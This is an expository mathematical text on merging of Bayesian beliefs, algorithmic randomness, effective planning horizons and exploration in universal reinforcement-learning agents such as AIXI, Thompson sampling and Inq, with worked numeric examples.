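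The construction runs each program to approximate the probabilities of histories with increasing accuracy, waiting for each value before requesting the next. It stops running a program if a value contradicts the earlier ones. At each stage, a fixed rule completes the values received so far into a full measure. If the program computes a measure, the completions converge to it. Otherwise, the values stop after finitely many, and the completion stops changing. This final completion is also a computable measure, because a program can contain any finite set of values. Every program thus leads to a computable measure, and every computable measure appears on the list. Weights such as $2^{-i}$ turn the list into a mixture whose approximations converge, although nobody can tell at any given time which completions are final.

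If the argument holds up, it weakens the case for treating $M$ as the natural universal mixture. Programs can approximate $M$ from below, which is an advantage, but a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, so $M$'s forecasts, like the new mixture's, can be computed only in the limit. The new mixture is a genuine measure, so it needs neither rescaling nor an end symbol, but it cannot learn that a process may stop. Whether it converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence needs a separate check, because Hutter and Muchnik's proof relies on $k$ extra bits being enough to describe the first $k$ hypotheses, and describing where a faulty program gets stuck may take many more.

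### Randomness defined by merging

Huttegger and colleagues turn the question around. They fix a true measure $P$ and ask on which sequences *every* suitable computable belief $Q$ comes to agree with it. The answer depends on four choices:

| Parameter | What it specifies | Choice in the main theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | How $P$ and $Q$ must agree before any observations | Finite total KL divergence |
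| Horizon | Which future events the comparison covers | The next observation |
| Distance | Total variation, Hellinger or KL | KL |
| Exponent | 0 if the distance must go to zero, $p \ge 1$ if its $p$-th powers must have a finite sum | 1 |

Throughout, the symbols are zeros and ones, and $P$ and $Q$ are computable and give every history positive probability. A sequence is merging random for $P$ if, for every such $Q$ that stands in the chosen relation to $P$, the distance between the forecasts of $P$ and $Q$ along the sequence satisfies the condition set by the exponent.

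The main theorem states that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for $P$ exactly when

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}_1(P, Q \mid h_t) < \infty \quad \text{for every computable } Q \text{ with } \sup_n \mathrm{KL}_n(P,Q) < \infty.$$

If we consider only those $Q$ for which the supremum is computable, the same condition describes exactly the Schnorr random sequences. By Pinsker's inequality, if the sum is finite, the one-step total variation distance goes to zero.

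In the earlier two-coin example, the total divergence rises to $\ln 100$, a computable number, so the forecasts converge on every Schnorr random sequence of the true coin. $M$ also has finite total divergence against every computable measure, but the theorem does not cover $M$ because $M$ is neither computable nor a measure.

Random sequences satisfy the condition because the one-step divergences along them have a finite sum. The expected value of this sum, taken over all sequences, is the total divergence, which is finite. The probability that the sum exceeds $2^n$ times its expected value is at most $2^{-n}$, and a program can list the histories on which this has already happened. These lists form a Martin-Löf test. A sequence with an infinite sum fails this test, so it cannot be random.

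For the converse, Huttegger and colleagues start from a test and build a belief $Q$ that merges badly on the sequences that fail it. They first convert the test into a computable running score whose total is finite on average but infinite on every failing sequence. At each step, they shift $Q$'s forecast away from $P$'s until the divergence equals the increase in the score. The total divergence is therefore also finite on average but infinite on every sequence that fails the test.

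A second theorem shows that Martin-Löf randomness still coincides with merging randomness for any fixed horizon of more than one step. In the Schnorr case, every sequence that meets the merging condition is Schnorr random, but it is not known whether every Schnorr random sequence meets it.

The relation between $P$ and $Q$ can itself be defined in terms of randomness. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando suggests that two computable Bayesians have compatible beliefs about the regularity of nature if they agree on which sequences are random. Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987 that a sequence random for $P$ is also random for $Q$ exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between their forecasts have a finite sum along it. Two Bayesians who agree on the random sequences will therefore converge in their next-step forecasts on every one of them. Huttegger and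 colleagues add that if every sequence random for $P$ is also random for $Q$, then $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$. By the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, $Q$ then merges fully with $P$, though again only with probability 1.

Determining which individual sequences guarantee full merging is harder, and Huttegger and colleagues have announced a companion article on this question. Their present proof does not carry over directly to full merging, because a program can calculate the one-step divergence after any history but can, in general, only approximate the distance over the whole future from below.

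## How far ahead a planning agent must predict

An agent that discounts later rewards may not need accurate beliefs about the whole infinite future. How far ahead it must predict depends on how fast its discounts shrink. We fix a policy $\pi$ to separate this question from the problem of choosing actions. The agent follows $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$ and estimates its future reward with a belief $\rho$. The true process is $\mu^\pi$, the belief about it is $\rho^\pi$, and the error in the estimate is the difference between $V_\rho^\pi(h)$ and $V_\mu^\pi(h)$.

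### The error in the value estimate

Suppose that step $t$ is about to begin after the history $h$, and split the discounted reward into the part from the next $m$ steps and the part from all later steps. Divided by $\Gamma_t$, the first part lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the next $m$ steps, so its expected values under $\rho^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$ differ by at most $D_m$. The second part lies between 0 and $\Gamma_{t+m}/\Gamma_t$ under both distributions, so its expected values differ by at most this share. Adding the two gives

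$$\bigl|V_\rho^\pi(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h)\bigr| \le D_m(\rho^\pi, \mu^\pi \mid h) + \frac{\Gamma_{t+m}}{\Gamma_t}.$$

Leike proves this bound with the last term doubled, because he bounds the late rewards separately under each distribution. If $\rho$ is a semimeasure, the bound holds for the measure obtained by adding an end symbol that brings no reward.

The bound holds for every $m$. A larger $m$ increases the first term and reduces the second. One can also treat each reward separately, since the reward at step $k$ depends only on the next $k - t + 1$ steps. This gives a sharper bound:

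$$\bigl|V_\rho^\pi(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h)\bigr| \le \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\, D_{k-t+1}(\rho^\pi, \mu^\pi \mid h).$$

The error is therefore at most a weighted average of the distances over longer and longer stretches, where the discounts supply the weights.

### Effective horizons

The effective horizon at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the smallest $m$ for which $\Gamma_{t+m}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$. With geometric discounting at $\gamma_k = 0.99^k$, this ratio is $0.99^m$ regardless of the agent's age $t$. It falls to 0.01 after $\ln 0.01 / \ln 0.99 \approx 458.2$ steps, so the horizon at tolerance 0.01 is 459 steps.

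With the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the remaining sum is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$ and the share beyond $m$ steps is $t/(t+m)$. This falls to 0.01 at $m = 99t$, so the agent has to look ahead to about 100 times its current age. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, compares these and other discounts. The table gives their horizons at tolerance 0.01, with approximate values in the second and fourth rows. (The second discount comes from Leike, whose formula for its horizon lacks a factor of 2 in the main term.)

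| Discount $\gamma_k$ | Horizon at age $t$ | At $t = 100$ | At $t = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99^k$ | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | $9.2\sqrt{t} + 21$ | 113 | 942 |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | $99t$ | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| $1/(k \ln^2 k)$ | $t^{100}$ | $10^{200}$ | $10^{400}$ |

If the horizon never exceeds a fixed $m$, as in the first row, weak merging is enough. For any $\varepsilon$, $D_m$ eventually stays below $\varepsilon$, so the error in the value stays below $2\varepsilon$. Under almost weak merging, the average error over time goes to zero instead. In the other rows, no fixed $m$ covers the horizon for long, and weak merging does not guarantee that $D_m$ becomes small when $m$ grows with $t$. The theorem by Huttegger and colleagues on horizons between the next observation and the whole future does not help here because it covers only a fixed number of steps.

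Geometric discounting also makes planning easier. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent that plans only $k$ steps ahead loses at most $\gamma^k$ of the value it could expect according to its own beliefs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that plans 459 steps ahead loses at most 0.01.

Hutter nevertheless sees good reasons for a growing horizon. For every fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess. With any geometric discount, a Bayes-optimal gambler may settle on a worse slot machine forever, because the benefit of finding a better one would come too late to matter. With quadratic discounts such as $1/k^2$, the gambler eventually does as well as someone who knows the machines. Hutter also finds it natural for farsightedness to grow with age, and remarks that people of age $k$ rarely plan more than $k$ years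 ahead.

An agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead can put off a reward forever. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent receives a single reward of $(k-1)/k$ if it first presses a button at step $k$. An agent that always looks two steps ahead plans to press the button at the next step, because the reward will then be slightly larger. When that step comes, it postpones again for the same reason, so it never presses the button. Discounts attached to fixed dates prevent such changes of plan. These discounts can be geometric or quadratic, and quadratic ones require much more of the agent's predictions.

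### A drifting coin

An example shows how weak merging can fail an agent with a growing horizon. Let the true observations be tosses of a fair coin, whatever the agent does. Let the agent believe that the tosses are independent and that the one at step $t$ shows 1 with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{4\sqrt{t}}.$$

The one-step distance is $1/(4\sqrt{t})$, which is 0.25 at the first step and 0.0025 at step 10,000. It goes to zero, so the belief merges weakly with the truth.

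Full merging fails by a criterion that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948, which *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* (2021) restates. It applies when the observations are independent under both distributions and, at each step, both rule out the same outcomes. Write $P_t$ and $Q_t$ for the true and the believed probabilities at step $t$, and let

$$a_t = \sum_x \sqrt{P_t(x)\,Q_t(x)}.$$

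This number is 1 if the two forecasts agree and less than 1 otherwise. If the infinite product of the $a_t$ is positive, each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. Otherwise the product is zero, and some event has probability 1 under one distribution and probability 0 under the other. The test by Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev generalizes this criterion to dependent observations.

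For the drifting coin,

$$a_t = \frac12\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{t}}} + \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{t}}}\,\right) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{32t}.$$

Because the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, the product goes to zero, but extremely slowly, roughly as $T^{-1/32}$ after $T$ tosses. It is still about 0.63 after a million tosses and falls below 0.01 only after more than $10^{63}$. Because the limit is zero, the truth is not absolutely continuous with respect to the belief. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), like Kalai and Lehrer, shows that absolute continuity is necessary for full merging. The infinite product remains zero after removing any finite number of factors, so the distance over the whole future is exactly 1 after every history.

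The long-run frequency of ones is 1/2 under both distributions, so it cannot separate them, but a weighted count can. The count adds $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ for a one at step $k$ and subtracts $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ for a zero. With probability 1, the total after $T$ tosses divided by $\ln T$ goes to 0 if the coin is fair and to 1/4 if the agent's belief is right. A million tosses provide only moderate evidence. The true probability that the total is less than half of what the agent expects is about 0.83, while the agent assigns this a probability of about 0.17.

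As in the Hellinger test, the criterion for a fair coin is that the squared errors have a finite sum. A 1965 theorem of Shepp gives the same criterion for real-valued measurements with suitably smooth noise when the forecast for the $k$-th measurement is shifted by $h_k$.

To find the distance over a finite stretch of many tosses, approximate the likelihood ratio's logarithm by a normal distribution. From step $t$ up to but not including step $u$, the two distributions are then as far apart as two bell curves whose centres differ by

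$$s = \sqrt{\sum_{k=t}^{u-1} \frac{1}{4k}} \approx \frac12\sqrt{\ln\frac{u}{t}}$$

standard deviations. The distance is about $2\Phi(s/2) - 1$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Current step $t$ | Next toss | Next 100 tosses | Up to step $2t$ | Up to step $100t$ | Whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 1 |
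| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 1 |

The distance over any fixed number of tosses goes to zero, but the distance up to step $2t$ does not change with $t$. The errors shrink as $t$ grows, but there are more of them between $t$ and $2t$, and the two effects cancel. This does not depend on the normal approximation. The product of the $a_k$ from $t$ to $2t$ is close to $2^{-1/32}$, or 0.979, so by general inequalities between the Hellinger and total variation distances, the total variation distance is between 0.021 and 0.21.

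For an agent with geometric discounting at 0.99, the weighted average of the distances is about 0.018 at step 10,000 and 0.0018 at step 1,000,000, and the agent's value estimates become accurate whatever the rewards are. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the same average tends to $1/\sqrt{33}$, or about 0.17.

### A bet that the agent always misprices

The value estimate may be right even if the bound fails to shrink, since the rewards might not depend on the events the agent predicts wrongly. To rule this out, suppose the rewards come from bets on the coin. A round begins at each step $t$ that is a power of 4. If the tosses from step $t$ to step $2t - 1$ contain more ones than zeros, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from $2t$ to $4t - 1$. Otherwise, it receives nothing.

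The true probability of winning is about 1/2. The agent expects the number of ones to exceed half the tosses by

$$\sum_{k=t}^{2t-1} \frac{1}{4\sqrt{k}} \approx \frac{\sqrt2 - 1}{2}\sqrt{t} \approx 0.21\sqrt{t}.$$

The standard deviation is $0.5\sqrt{t}$, so the expected excess is about 0.41 standard deviations, which corresponds to a winning probability of 0.66. The agent overestimates its chances by 0.16 in every round, regardless of the round's length.

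The payout has to extend over many steps because a single reward at step $2t$, seen from step $t$, would have a weight of only about $1/(4t)$, and valuing it wrongly would soon not matter. The steps from $2t$ to $4t - 1$ together have a weight of 1/4, and the payouts of the following rounds have weights of 1/16, 1/64 and so on, for a total of 1/3. At the start of each round, the agent therefore estimates the value of betting at 0.22, but the true value is 0.17.

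This error can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that before each round, the agent can choose a guaranteed reward of 0.58 at every payout step instead of the bet. Always choosing the guaranteed reward has a value of 0.19. The agent prefers the bet every time and ends up with less, even though its forecasts of the next toss become almost perfect.

An agent with geometric discounting does not have this difficulty. When the round starts at step 1,024, all the steps from the first payout onwards together have a weight of about 0.00003. By the time the payout matters to the agent, the agent has seen most of the tosses that determine the payout, and it predicts the few remaining ones well.

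The agent in this example never changes its forecasts, even after losses, because its belief treats the tosses as independent. Laplace's rule learns from past tosses, but it has the same weakness. After 5,050 ones in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, it gives a probability of about 0.76 to more ones than zeros in the next 10,000. The size and direction of its error vary from round to round, but the average size stays near 0.20 forever, because its estimate of the bias improves only as fast as the rounds get longer.

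### On-policy value convergence

Full merging solves the problem for every discount, because the error in the value can never exceed $D_\infty$. Leike combines this with the results for bounded horizons in a theorem on on-policy value convergence, which holds for every policy $\pi$:

| Merging of $\rho^\pi$ with $\mu^\pi$ | Condition on the discounts | Error in the value of $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Goes to 0 with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1 |
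| Weak | Bounded effective horizon | Goes to 0 with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1 |
| Almost weak | Bounded effective horizon | Averages to 0 over time with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1 |

A Bayesian mixture $\xi$ over a countable class of environments satisfies the first condition if the class contains $\mu$. In that case $\xi^\pi$ dominates $\mu^\pi$ with constant $w_\mu$, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem

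$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with } \mu^\pi\text{-probability } 1,$$

where $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps. Hutter had proved a weaker version in 2005, in which the expected size of the error goes to zero. That version leaves open whether large errors keep recurring with ever smaller probability.

Other predictors have similar guarantees. According to Leike, the value estimates also converge for an agent that adopts the single environment with the shortest total code length. For the speed prior, the average error converges to zero if the horizon is bounded and a program can estimate the environment's probabilities in polynomial time. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that judges each policy by the worst of its most probable environments. With probability 1, the predictions of all environments in this changing set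 converge to the truth along the policy the agent actually follows.

With geometric discounting, dominance also limits how often the estimates can be wrong. If one squares the weighted-average bound, applies Pinsker's inequality and adds up over all steps, each one-step divergence counts at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times. The expected squared errors in the value therefore add up to at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/w_\mu)}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

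For $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 3,466, so the expected number of steps at which the estimate is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 347,000. This is 100 times the limit for errors of that size in predicting the next percept. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the one-step divergence at step $i$ affects the estimates at all earlier steps and is counted about $i/2$ times, so the calculation gives no finite limit.

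Convergence can therefore take very long if the horizon grows. Suppose an agent gives the fair coin a weight of 0.01 and the drifting coin 0.99. The theorem guarantees it will eventually price the bets correctly, but a toss at step $t$ shifts the log-odds towards the fair coin by only about $1/(8t)$ on average. The expected log-odds reach zero, where the two coins are equally probable, after about $4 \times 10^{15}$ tosses. After a million tosses, they still correspond to odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of the drifting coin, so the agent misprices the bets almost as badly as if it had never considered a fair coin.

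Leike argues from these results that "merging is the essential property for general AI". Merging ensures that an agent correctly values its own policy, although the kind of merging required depends on the discounts. A particular agent may not need merging. For example, a chess program that also observes a coin, and is always wrong about the coin's bias, never merges with its environment in any sense, but it can still estimate its chances of winning correctly. An agent built for unknown tasks cannot know in advance which observations its rewards will depend on, so Leike's claim is reasonable for such an agent, but only for valuing its own policy. An agent that chooses between policies must also estimate the values of policies it does not follow, which the theorem does not cover.

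## Predictions about actions the agent does not take

An agent whose beliefs merge fully with its environment learns the value of its own policy, but it may stay wrong forever about the value of every other policy. Full merging compares the distributions $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$, which cover only histories that the policy $\pi$ can produce. If two environments differ only after actions that $\pi$ never takes, they generate the same distribution over histories under $\pi$, so the agent cannot tell them apart however long it follows $\pi$. In Leike's terms, an agent learns on-policy when it learns the value of the policy it follows, and off-policy when it learns the value of a different one.

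### An action the agent never tries

Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 at every step until the agent first takes B. From then on, every reward is 1 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one, whatever the agent does. The agent gives the good environment a weight of 0.4 and the bad one 0.6.

Under these beliefs, using B now has a value of 0.4, and playing A forever has a value of 0.5. Playing A provides no information about B, so waiting does not increase B's value. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore always plays A, however it discounts.

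Both environments always give a reward of 0.5 for A, so the agent's forecasts are perfect from the first step and $D_\infty$ is zero. Each reward it observes is equally likely in both environments, so the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6 forever. The agent values its own policy correctly. But if the environment is good, it gets 0.5 less reward per step than the best policy would, and its estimate of B's value stays off by 0.6.

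The mixture gives the true environment substantial weight, so a grain of truth is not enough for good decisions. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) remark in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that Bayesian agents can fall short of optimal behaviour even with a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive weight.

The example depends partly on B's permanent effect. Suppose instead that B pays 1 at each use in the good environment and 0 in the bad one, and that the agent can always return to A. With geometric discounting at 0.99, trying B once and then keeping the better action has a value of

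$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.697,$$

so the agent tries B at the first step. But if its weight on the good environment is below 1/101, it still never tries B. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the corresponding threshold at step $t$ is $1/(t+2)$, which eventually falls below any positive weight. A growing horizon thus makes prediction harder but encourages exploration. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* cites a more general theorem of Hutter's for environments in which the next percept depends only on the current one and the action, and in which the agent can always get back to any situation. There, a Bayes-optimal agent with an unbounded horizon approaches the optimal value.

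An agent may also explore at first and then stop too soon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent discounts at 0.9 and assigns a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action never gives a reward. Trying the risky action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, so the agent should explore early. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, its weight on that hypothesis is 102/103, and another attempt has a value of at most 0.455. It then takes the safe action forever, even if the risky one starts to give rewards at step 1,000.

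### Small errors about rare actions

Between always taking an action and never taking it, there is the case of an agent that takes it occasionally. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the true and the believed joint distributions of the agent's next action and the percepts that follow. Suppose that the agent takes action $a$ with true probability $p$, and let $E$ be any event concerning the percepts. If $Q$ is off by at most $e$ both for "$a$ and $E$" and for $a$ alone, then

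$$\bigl|P(E \mid a) - Q(E \mid a)\bigr| \le \frac{|P(a \cap E) - Q(a \cap E)|}{p} + Q(E \mid a)\,\frac{|Q(a) - p|}{p} \le \frac{2e}{p}.$$

The second term is zero if the agent knows its own action probabilities, but it may matter for an agent that is uncertain about its later actions. If $e$ is the total variation distance, the bound improves to $e/p$ even for such an agent. The factor 2 would be needed only if $Q$ overestimated the probability of $a$ and underestimated that of "$a$ and $E$", each by $e$. $Q$ would then overestimate the probability of "$a$ without $E$" by $2e$, but a total variation distance of $e$ allows an error of at most $e$ on any event.

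The bound of $e/p$ can be exact. In the two-action example, suppose the environment is good and the agent plays B with probability 0.01. The true probability of "B, then reward 1" is 0.01, and the believed probability is 0.004. The joint forecast is off by only 0.006, but the forecast given B is off by $0.006/0.01 = 0.6$.

For a plan of several steps, one has to divide by the probability that the agent carries out the whole plan. If the plan consists of ten particular actions, each with probability 0.05, this probability is about $10^{-13}$, so the joint forecast would have to be accurate to 15 decimal places to guarantee an error below 0.01 for the plan.

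### Exploration with a floor and exploration that fades

If the agent takes every action with probability at least $p$ at every step, it eventually learns the consequences of all actions. Any $m$-step plan then has probability at least $p^m$, a positive constant. Under weak merging, the joint error over $m$ steps goes to zero, so the error for every plan of that length does too. With a bounded effective horizon, this is enough to estimate the value of every policy accurately.

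However, the floor slows learning. If the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$, the upper bound on the expected number of errors above 0.1 rises from 3,470 to 347,000 for forecasts conditional on an action with probability 0.01.

Exploration also continues to reduce the agent's reward after it has learned everything. If B always gives a reward of 0 and A gives 0.5, a minimum probability of 0.01 for B reduces the expected reward by 0.005 at every step. In the original example, where the first use of B is irreversible, an agent with this minimum first uses B after 100 steps on average, and the probability that it avoids B for 1,000 steps is about 0.00004.

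Exploration that fades avoids the permanent cost, but it must not fade too fast. If the agent explores B at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, the probability that it never does so is

$$\prod_{t \ge 1} \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\Bigr) = \frac12.$$

If the agent instead explores B with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, the product goes to zero, so the agent is certain to explore B eventually. It explores B only about 13 times in the first million steps, and the average loss per step goes to zero.

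The bound on total loss shows what such a schedule achieves for a Bayesian mixture. If $p_t$ is the probability of exploring B at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t p_t\,\mathrm{KL}_1(\mu, \xi \mid h_{t-1}, \text{B})\Bigr] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where the divergence compares the true and the predicted next percept after B. If the $p_t$ have an infinite sum, the divergence cannot stay above a fixed level forever, except with probability zero. It may still return to that level at rare times. Cohen and colleagues point out that exploration with probability $1/t$ may miss features of an environment that are visible only at exponentially spaced steps. For instance, if B reveals something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability $1/(t+1)$ has a 42% chance of never using B at any of them.

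Plans of several steps cause trouble as well. If a lever does something only when the agent pulls it twice in a row, the expected number of double pulls under the same schedule is

$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \frac{1}{(t+1)(t+2)} = \frac12,$$

so the agent may well never discover the effect. Agents for general environments therefore need longer bursts of exploration, or some way of directing exploration to where there is something to learn.

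### Dogmatic priors

An agent that does not explore may keep the biases of its prior forever. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how extreme this can be for AIXI. For any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any small $\varepsilon > 0$, they construct a universal mixture for which $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one after every history that is consistent with $\pi$ and in which the expected value of continuing with $\pi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$.

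The construction adds one hypothesis $\nu$ to an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the environment $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. At the first deviation it switches to a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The mixture $\xi'$ is universal because it gives every environment in the class a positive weight. On histories consistent with $\pi$, its two parts, $\nu$ and $\xi$, give the same probabilities, so their relative weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating from $\pi$ has a value of 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value under $\xi'$ is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expects a value of 0.02 from $\pi$ will keep following $\pi$,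 even if another policy would give a reward of 1 at every step.

While the agent follows $\pi$, its forecasts are the same as those of $\xi$, so the dogmatic prior does not harm on-policy prediction. On the universal machine that corresponds to $\xi'$, ordinary programs are only seven bits longer for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Seven extra bits would hardly matter for sequence prediction, but here they determine how the agent acts for the rest of its lifetime.

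Leike and Hutter describe several consequences of a dogmatic prior. An agent rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly can end up getting only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent choosing among several slot machines can get stuck on any machine that pays something. An agent that plans only one step ahead avoids this problem in the prediction task, because a later hell does not deter it.

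One objection is that nobody would choose this prior, because it puts nearly all of its weight on one peculiar hypothesis (about 99% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$), and a machine that does this seems unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree that such a machine should count as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but the reference machine would still have to be chosen.

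The problem also arises without extreme priors, as the two-action example shows. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports a proof by Laurent Orseau that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior approaches optimal behaviour in all computable environments, even on average over time, because such an agent eventually stops exploring.

### Equilibria with wrong beliefs

Game theorists have studied the same gap between what players observe and what they need to know. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to their beliefs about the other players. These beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise. In a Nash equilibrium, beliefs about such situations must be correct too.

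A standard example has three players. The first two decide in turn whether to continue or quit, and each receives 1 if both continue. If either quits, the third player picks left or right without knowing who quit. Left gives the first player 3 and the second nothing, and right does the reverse. If the first player expects right and the second expects left, both continue, and neither ever learns what the third player would have done.

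No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. If the third player picks left with probability $q$, the first player gets $3q$ on average by quitting, and the second gets $3(1-q)$. These values add up to 3, so at least one of them would get 1.5 or more on average by quitting.

Subjective equilibrium, which Kalai and Lehrer introduced in the same year, applies a similar idea to repeated games. In such an equilibrium, each player's beliefs assign the right probabilities to the actual course of play but may be wrong about everything else. Full merging leads players towards this equilibrium because their beliefs about the actual course of play become accurate.

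To derive a Nash equilibrium from this, Kalai and Lehrer assume that players know their own payoffs and observe all actions. One can then construct a Nash equilibrium with approximately the same course of play, in which the other players respond to each deviation as the deviating player expects. The real opponents might respond differently, so a player may still be missing a profitable deviation. The result therefore describes the observed course of play.

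This is of little help to an agent in a fixed environment. An agent that always plays A behaves optimally for an environment in which B gives a reward of 0. If B actually gives a reward of 1, the agent still gets 0.5 less at every step than it would by playing B.

### Agents designed to explore

It is not obvious what one can reasonably demand of an exploring agent. A traditional criterion is Pareto optimality, which requires that no other policy do better in some environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this criterion in the class of all computable environments, because for every policy there are environments that reward it and punish the alternatives.

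Asymptotic optimality is more demanding. It requires that the difference

$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t)$$

go to zero in every environment $\mu$ of the class. In the strong version this happens with probability 1, and in the weak version the average difference over time goes to zero with probability 1. Both values start from the history that the agent has actually produced. As Lattimore and Hutter note, an agent that has walked into a state with no reward and no exit therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

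A Bayesian agent can achieve a version of asymptotic optimality if it acts on random samples from its beliefs. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the two-action example, each draw yields the good environment with probability 0.4, so the agent first tries B after 2.5 draws on average.

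*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that for any countable class that contains the true environment, the expected difference between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. Part of the proof resembles the $e/p$ bound. With probability at least $w^2$, the agent draws an environment of weight $w$ twice in a row and so follows that environment's optimal policy throughout the relevant stretch. The error in predicting the consequences of that policy is therefore at most the on-policy error divided by $w^2$, which is 6.25 times the on-policy error when $w = 0.4$. The true environment's weight does not go to zero, so the agent learns what the optimal policy for that environment would achieve. The difference in value need not go to zero with probability 1, because the agent may occasionally draw a wrong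 environment and follow its optimal policy for a whole horizon.

Another approach is to give the agent a bonus for exploring. In simple problems, the bonus can depend on how rarely the agent has tried an action, but in general environments the same situation may never recur. Optimistic agents instead act as if they were in the most favourable environment still consistent with the evidence. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such agents are asymptotically optimal for finite classes of environments. In the example, an optimistic agent uses B immediately.

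One can also measure directly how much the agent expects to learn. The information gain of a percept is the KL divergence of the new weights from the old ones. Playing A has an expected gain of zero, and the first use of B has an expected gain of

$$0.4 \ln\frac{1}{0.4} + 0.6 \ln\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 0.67 \text{ nats}.$$

The BayesExp agent explores in bursts whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal.

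The strongest guarantee belongs to Inq, the "inquisitive" agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe. Inq considers expeditions, which are plans of $m$ steps chosen to maximize the expected information gain $G$. At each step it follows a given $m$-step expedition with probability

$$\min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,G\Bigr\},$$

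where $\eta$ is a constant. It also considers expeditions that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier, so there are at most $m$ of each length. The probabilities then add up to at most 1, and Inq spends the remaining probability on the action that its beliefs favour.

The proof starts from the prior's finite entropy, which means Inq can gain only a finite amount of information. If the best $m$-step expedition kept having a substantial expected gain, Inq would keep completing such expeditions and gain an infinite amount. The expected gain of the best expedition, and therefore of every $m$-step plan, must go to zero. The squared error in the predicted probability of any outcome of a plan is at most the plan's expected gain divided by the true environment's current weight. Since that weight stays above some positive number, Inq's forecasts converge for all $m$-step plans, including those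 it does not follow. This is weak merging for every course of action, and with a bounded effective horizon, it makes Inq strongly asymptotically optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter had earlier proved that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible for computable discounts, but their proof covers only deterministic policies. Suppose action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A deterministic agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal must eventually stop taking long runs of "down", so it cannot discover whether such a run would unlock a reward of 1 forever. Inq avoids this contradiction by exploring at random, because its exploration probability can go to zero while it still explores infinitely often.

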